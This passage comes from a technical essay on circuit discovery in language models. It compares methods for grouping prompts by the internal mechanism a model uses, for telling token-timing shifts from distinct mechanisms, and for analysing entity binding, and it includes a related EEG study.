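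*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* is more pessimistic, concluding that a complete task circuit may be out of reach because people can phrase a task in countless ways and researchers could never find a circuit for every prompt template. Someone who intervenes on a circuit to change a model's behaviour also couldn't predict the effect on a wording they had not tested. The paper also treats the use of several circuits for name completion as a weakness of the models, since a person can solve every such prompt with one rule and the extra circuits are redundant.

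*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes an intermediate approach: sort prompts by the mechanism the model seems to use on them, then find a circuit for each group, whether or not the groups match the templates.

The pessimistic argument assumes that an unlimited number of wordings requires an unlimited number of circuits, which the evidence doesn't yet support. In GPT-2 small, the verb task's roughly 30 templates formed only two clusters, and the 15 name-completion templates also formed two. If most new wordings join an existing cluster, a few circuits could cover a task well. Pythia's clusters were smaller and more numerous, which is less encouraging.

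Circuits from separate clusters can also be related. In the transfer experiments on GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts that mention the repeated name first scored 0.55 on the other name order, almost as much as the dedicated circuit's 0.59. The circuit for the other order scored only 0.52 on prompts that mention the repeated name first, compared with 0.85 for the dedicated circuit. The first circuit therefore works nearly as well as a dedicated one on both orders, although Franco and colleagues found a clean split. They made a finer comparison, which included the signals that pass along each edge as well as the edges themselves, and found that the same head can receive different signals in the two cases.

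Researchers could test the disagreement by finding groups on some templates and then counting how many held-out templates an existing circuit explains. They would have to fix the unit, the scoring method, the ablation and the required faithfulness in advance, since each can change the number of groups. The count should also include wordings from ordinary text, because templates written by one team may resemble one another more than real requests do.

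## How can a difference in timing be told from a difference in mechanism?

When activations differ between prompts, the model may be running one mechanism at different tokens or layers, or it may be running several mechanisms. If there is only one, realigning the prompts should make the activations match. If there are several, each needs its own description, and averaging the realigned activations would blend them.

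An ordinary average can't tell us which is true. Suppose we measure the strength of one attention head at four tokens:

| | Half of the prompts | Other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism that shifts | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 0 |
| Two mechanisms | 0, 6, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 0 |

In the bottom row, this head performs the computation on half of the prompts and a different head performs it on the rest. The standard deviation at tokens 2 and 3 is also 3 in both rows. The rows differ only in how the values at the two tokens vary together. With a shift, one value is high and the other is zero, so their correlation is −1. With two mechanisms, both are high or both are zero, so the correlation is +1. The mean and variance at each position are therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart.

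### Sorting, realigning and predicting

The simplest check is to sort the prompts by timing before averaging. In the name-completion task, a researcher could group prompts by the position of the repeated name and average the activations within each group. If the same mechanism acts at different times, the group averages should have the same shape at different positions. The positions used for grouping should come from the text or from components that are not in the averages, to avoid the false peaks described earlier.

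Another check is to realign the prompts and measure what variation remains. Some always will, because the prompts contain different words. A fair comparison is the variation between prompts with the same timing, such as two prompts from one template with different names. Let $D_{\text{raw}}$ be the mean squared difference between prompts with different timing, $D_{\text{aligned}}$ the difference after realignment, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the difference between prompts with the same timing. The share of the extra variation that timing explains is then

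$$\frac{D_{\text{raw}}-D_{\text{aligned}}}{D_{\text{raw}}-D_{\text{same}}}$$

Suppose the difference between two prompts is 18 before realignment and 5 after, and the difference between prompts with the same timing is 4. Timing then explains 13 of the 14 points above that baseline, or 93%. The prompts with the same timing should be realigned in the same way, since a flexible warp reduces any difference, including one that timing didn't cause.

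A good match still doesn't prove there is one mechanism. If head A acts at token 2 on half of the prompts and head B acts at token 3 on the rest, their combined output in the residual stream can look like one signal that moves. We have to look at the heads separately to see the switch. A difference in depth can also make one mechanism look like two, because a step that happens two layers later has to use different heads even if it does the same thing.

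We can also compare two models of the data:

$$x_k(t)\approx r(t-\tau_k)\qquad\text{or}\qquad x_k(t)\approx r_{c_k}(t)$$

In the shift model, every prompt $k$ follows one reference waveform $r$, shifted by $\tau_k$. In the mixture model, each prompt belongs to a group $c_k$ with its own waveform and no shift. A mixture with enough groups can reproduce any set of shifts, so it will often fit the training data better. A fairer test uses new prompts, estimating the shift or group from some heads and scoring the prediction on others. Prompts in which the step falls at a position absent from the training data are especially useful, because the shift model can predict them but the mixture has no waveform for that position. If neither model does well, a third can combine them by giving each group its own waveform that can shift. This comparison appears to be only a proposal so far for a language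 model's activations.

### A strategy that the instructions did not determine

Timing and mechanism can vary together. For example, a person's slow trials may be the ones where they check the answer before responding. Den Otter, Weindel and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Sequence models for by-trial decoding of cognitive strategies from neural data*. They reanalysed EEG recordings from 20 people who did a contrast-judgement task like the one described earlier, with instructions that sometimes stressed speed and sometimes accuracy.

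Using HMP, which estimates when brief events occur on each trial, the researchers found three events under speed instructions and four under accuracy instructions. They called the extra event "Confirmation" because it came between the decision and the response. But HMP assumes that every trial in a condition has the same events, so it can't detect whether a person checks the answer on only some of the speed trials.

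The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict HMP's event probabilities from the EEG. In the training labels, Confirmation never happened on speed trials. On recordings outside the training set, the network still gave some speed trials a substantial probability of Confirmation. The researchers scored each trial by adding up this probability over time and dividing by the response time.

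Trials with higher scores more often ended in a correct answer. They also more often contained a second burst of activity in the hand muscles before the button press, which can indicate a change of mind. Both relationships were stronger when people were told to answer quickly. In a second dataset, from 25 people who judged the direction of moving dots, trials with higher scores were again more often correct.

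Den Otter and colleagues then sorted each person's trials into thirds by the network's score, separately for each instruction, and fitted HMP again. The fourth event appeared in the highest third of the speed trials and disappeared from the lowest third of the accuracy trials. Sorting by score selects trials whose EEG resembles Confirmation, which can produce this pattern by itself, so the refit is weaker evidence than it looks. The answers and muscle activity are better evidence because the network was never given them.

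The researchers also tried to stop the network from relying on absolute time. During training, they randomly shifted the start and end of each trial by up to 250 milliseconds and gave the network each sample's relative position between the stimulus and the response. Without this input, average error rose from 0.61 to 4.72, so the network still depended heavily on timing. Slow trials also leave more time for both an additional brain event and a second muscle burst, and dividing by response time may not fully correct for this. Comparing trials with equal response times would be a stricter test.

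### Prompts on which the mechanisms disagree

With a network, unlike a brain, it is possible to write prompts on which each proposed mechanism predicts a different answer, copy an activation between them and see which answer comes out. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, did this for entity binding, using prompts that list who loves what and then ask about one person:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
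|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| The question is about | Tim | Ann |
| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second prompt and copied it to the last token of the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. The two tokens have the same role, so the swap makes sense. What the model answers next depends on what the copied activation contains:

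| Mechanism | What the activation contains | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the place of the pair (second) | jam |
| Lexical | the person in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |

If the model used only the positional mechanism, the patch would always produce the answer from the indicated place. In Gemma-2-2B-it, it largely did so when that place was at the start or end of a list of 20 groups of entities. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the others came from neighbouring places, as if the position signal had blurred, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms produced more of the rest.

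The model relied mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer was the last word of its group and on the reflexive one when it was the first, because a token can't store information about words that come after it. In "Tim loves tea", for example, the token "tea" can store information about Tim, but not the reverse. The researchers found a similar pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

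The reflexive result could also be explained if the copied activation already contained the answer "pie" and the model repeated it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with answers that did not occur in the original prompt, such as "cod". Copying the same layer no longer produced the word, as expected if the activation held a pointer with nothing to point to. Copying the next layer did produce it, so the model could output a word missing from its prompt.

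They then built a model that predicts the score of the entity in each group $i$ after a patch:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve whose width depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each support a single group, and the weights $w$ come from the data. The researchers fitted the model to 70% of the 8,000 combinations of the three places and used half of the rest as the test set. These are the average similarities to Gemma's actual predictions, where 1 is a perfect match:

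| Model | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Position only, exact | 0.44 |
| Every entity equally likely | 0.50 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.76 |
| Three mechanisms, exact position | 0.85 |
| Three mechanisms, blurred position | 0.95 |

The researchers emphasise that the model with all three mechanisms scores 0.95, against 0.44 for the exact positional model. But the exact positional model is a weak baseline, since it does worse than treating all entities as equally likely. A single positional mechanism with some jitter reaches 0.76, so it explains much of the behaviour on its own. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.95 is the better measure of what the other two mechanisms add.

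The mechanisms also work together on the same prompt. For instance, when the lexical and positional signals indicated nearby groups, the lexical signal became stronger and the positional signal weaker. A method that assigns each prompt to exactly one mechanism can't represent this interaction.

### Grouping prompts by attribution

The patching test requires a researcher to think of the mechanisms in advance. DCD-Cluster, the grouping method in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looks for groups without being told what distinguishes them:

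1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute attribution, and record only which edges are in the set.
3. Compress these records to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Find a separate circuit for each group.

Circuits found on different groups of prompts will differ somewhat by chance. The researchers therefore also divided the prompts at random into the same number of groups, with the same sizes, and found a circuit for each.

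DCD-Cluster clearly did better than the random split on mixtures of different tasks. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, circuits from the name-completion groups did well on name completion and scored near zero on almost all repeated sequences, and the reverse held for the other groups. Circuits from random groups worked on both tasks.

Variants of a single task were harder to separate. In the transfer experiments described earlier, seven of the 136 pairs failed in both directions, and DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven. It put every name-completion prompt and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment.

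The circuits' faithfulness gave less decisive evidence. For four of the seven pairs, the faithfulness scores formed two clear blocks, meaning that different circuits covered different variants. A fifth pair had a weaker, lopsided pattern. Random groups also showed a boundary in two of the seven pairs, so DCD-Cluster's advantage over them is small. For the other 129 pairs, DCD-Cluster's circuits did not consistently show more structure than those from random groups.

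The researchers also gave the method the right number of groups to use when sorting variants of one task. When the method set the number automatically, it typically made about ten groups for only two or three variants. Someone with an unfamiliar set of prompts would not know the right number, and the researchers describe choosing it automatically as an open problem.

Inputs can form a clean group without using a separate mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, additions phrased as "How much is 20 plus 40?" formed their own group. But circuits found on two other phrasings scored 1.01 and 1.03 on these prompts, as good as the 1.00 from the circuit found on this phrasing. The grouping reflected differences in the edges that did not affect what the circuits could do. It did not separate inputs by every visible difference, however, and mixed entity-binding lists with commas and lists with full stops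 in equal numbers.

The choice of attribution method could also change the groups. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the scores that two methods gave to the same components on the same prompt and found an average rank correlation of only 0.36. A grouping that appears with both methods would be more convincing than a grouping that appears with only one.

DCD-Cluster has an advantage for separating timing from mechanism because it pools each edge's scores over positions, so a shift in token position alone should not create groups. A shift in depth could still create them, because it brings in different heads and edges.

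### A circuit for each prompt from one run

Activation patching needs a second prompt with matching positions. Franco and colleagues avoid this with ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run of the model on a single prompt. It asks why each attention head attends where it does. In its simplest form, the score that a head gives to token $s$ from token $d$ is

$$x_d^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_s=\sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

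Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that turn them into a query and a key. The right-hand side splits the score into contributions from pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$, where each pair has a strength $\sigma_k$. A candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions.

ACC++ estimates how much each candidate signal contributes to the attention weight, then removes the largest contributors one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. Suppose a head's scores for three tokens are 3, 0 and 0, which gives the first token 91% of the attention. If one signal supplies 2 of the 3 points and another supplies 1, removing the larger signal reduces the share to 58%, and removing both reduces it to 33%. With a threshold of 50%, both signals join the circuit. A signal that raises all three scores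 equally would not join, because removing it leaves the attention unchanged.

The method starts from components that directly affect the score of the right answer and works backwards through the heads that sent the signals. Its two main weaknesses are that it sets its threshold by a rule of thumb and that it doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward block to write its signal.

Franco and colleagues compared prompts by treating each circuit as a set of edges with their directions. They ignored token positions, so moving the same step to another token doesn't by itself make two circuits different. They applied this method to 3,000 name-completion prompts, half with each order of the names, and found the clusters described earlier, which followed name order in GPT-2 small and wording in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model, the circuits didn't group cleanly by either.

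In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9 is a head that copies the right name to the output. It appears in the typical circuit for both name orders but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, "Kelly", comes second, and four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as the second item in a parallel pair. When the right name comes first, that signal would indicate the wrong person, and the head relies on more general cues about repetition and sentence structure.

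This looks like a real difference in how the model finds the name, but it is also a difference in position that the model has encoded as content. The descriptions are tentative because a language model wrote them and only 63% of GPT-2's signals passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fit.

Two clusters of prompts can share nearly the whole mechanism. In Pythia, prompts about people "working at" a place and people "commuting to" a place fall into different clusters, yet their typical circuits use almost all the same heads. One difference is that a head also acts on the second "to" in the commuting prompts, perhaps because the model has to tell the two occurrences of "to" apart.

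Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and ran it on a multilingual model, mGPT. Most of the same heads and feed-forward blocks were active in all four languages. The circuits clustered first by name order and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese mixing the most. The distance between circuits also rose with the distance between languages, with a correlation of 0.83 when language distance was measured by grammar and 0.88 when it was measured by ancestry. But these correlations are based on only six pairs of languages, and each language appears in three of them.

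The clustering ignores positions, so it can't separate the languages just because a translation's word order moves a step to another token. But French and English words also enter the network as different vectors, so the same step could receive its information along different directions in each language. Language-specific signals therefore don't establish that the model solves the task differently in each language.

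### The first box and the eighth

Entity binding is a hard case because the change in the prompt is itself a change of position. In the transfer experiments of *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, one group of prompts lists eight objects in eight boxes and then asks what is in one of them. The eight variants share a template and differ only in which box the question is about. These are the faithfulness scores in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

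| Question about box | First-box circuit | Eighth-box circuit | Dedicated circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The paper's text describes the first-box circuit as falling from 0.93 on first-box questions to 0.27 on eighth-box questions. According to the paper's detailed results, the circuit scores 0.80 on first-box questions, and 0.93 is the eighth-box circuit's score on eighth-box questions. The loss of 0.66 is correct as the difference between the two circuits on eighth-box questions.

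A shift in token position is an unlikely explanation, because these scores are also pooled over positions. The design of the prompts rules it out more directly. To score the edges, the researchers compared each prompt with one that had the same list but a different box letter in the question. Tokens before that letter can't attend to it, so their activations are identical in both prompts and contribute nothing to the scores. The circuits therefore describe only what happens from the box letter to the end of the prompt, and these tokens have the same positions in all eight variants.

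The eight questions differ in where in the list the model has to fetch the answer from. If the same parts fetched it equally well from every place, the first-box circuit would work on all eight questions. It doesn't, which suggests that the model uses different parts for different places, or the same parts with different importance. A part that helps a little with the first box and a lot with the eighth could miss the cut-off for the first-box circuit. The eighth-box circuit does well on all eight questions, which suggests that the last box needs something extra rather than an entirely separate mechanism. The evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the first-box and eighth-box circuits each fall short on the other's questions.

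The three mechanisms in *Mixing Mechanisms* offer a partial explanation. In the models tested, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the balance between mechanisms changed with the position in the list. In the box prompts, the object comes before its box, so the model should rely more on the positional and reflexive mechanisms than on the lexical one. DCD-Cluster's results also suggest that the ends of the list differ from the middle, since in both Qwen and Llama it put the first and eighth boxes into groups of their own and mixed the ones in between.

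But this account doesn't explain why the first-box circuit does much worse on the eighth box than on the middle ones. If the model relies on the positional mechanism at both ends, the circuit should do better on the eighth. The model may use different heads to recognise the last item than the first, even if both sets of heads produce a signal for position. The patching experiments used lists of 20 groups, so the balance between mechanisms could also be different with eight.

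Gur-Arieh and colleagues also separated place in a list from distance in tokens by inserting filler sentences between the groups in a similar box task. In Gemma-2-2B-it, the balance between mechanisms stayed much the same through a tenfold increase in length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal blurred. At 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The order of the list stayed the same throughout, so a large enough shift in token position can change which mechanism the model relies on.

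The two lines of work could be combined on the eight-box prompts. A researcher could write a second prompt for each question so that the positional and reflexive mechanisms predict different answers, then measure their balance at every place in the list. Repeating the patch without the edges found only in the eighth-box circuit would show which mechanism those edges support. If the positional answers disappeared only for the eighth box, the model would have a separate way of finding the last item. If they became weaker at every place, the eighth box would depend more on parts that the model uses for every box.
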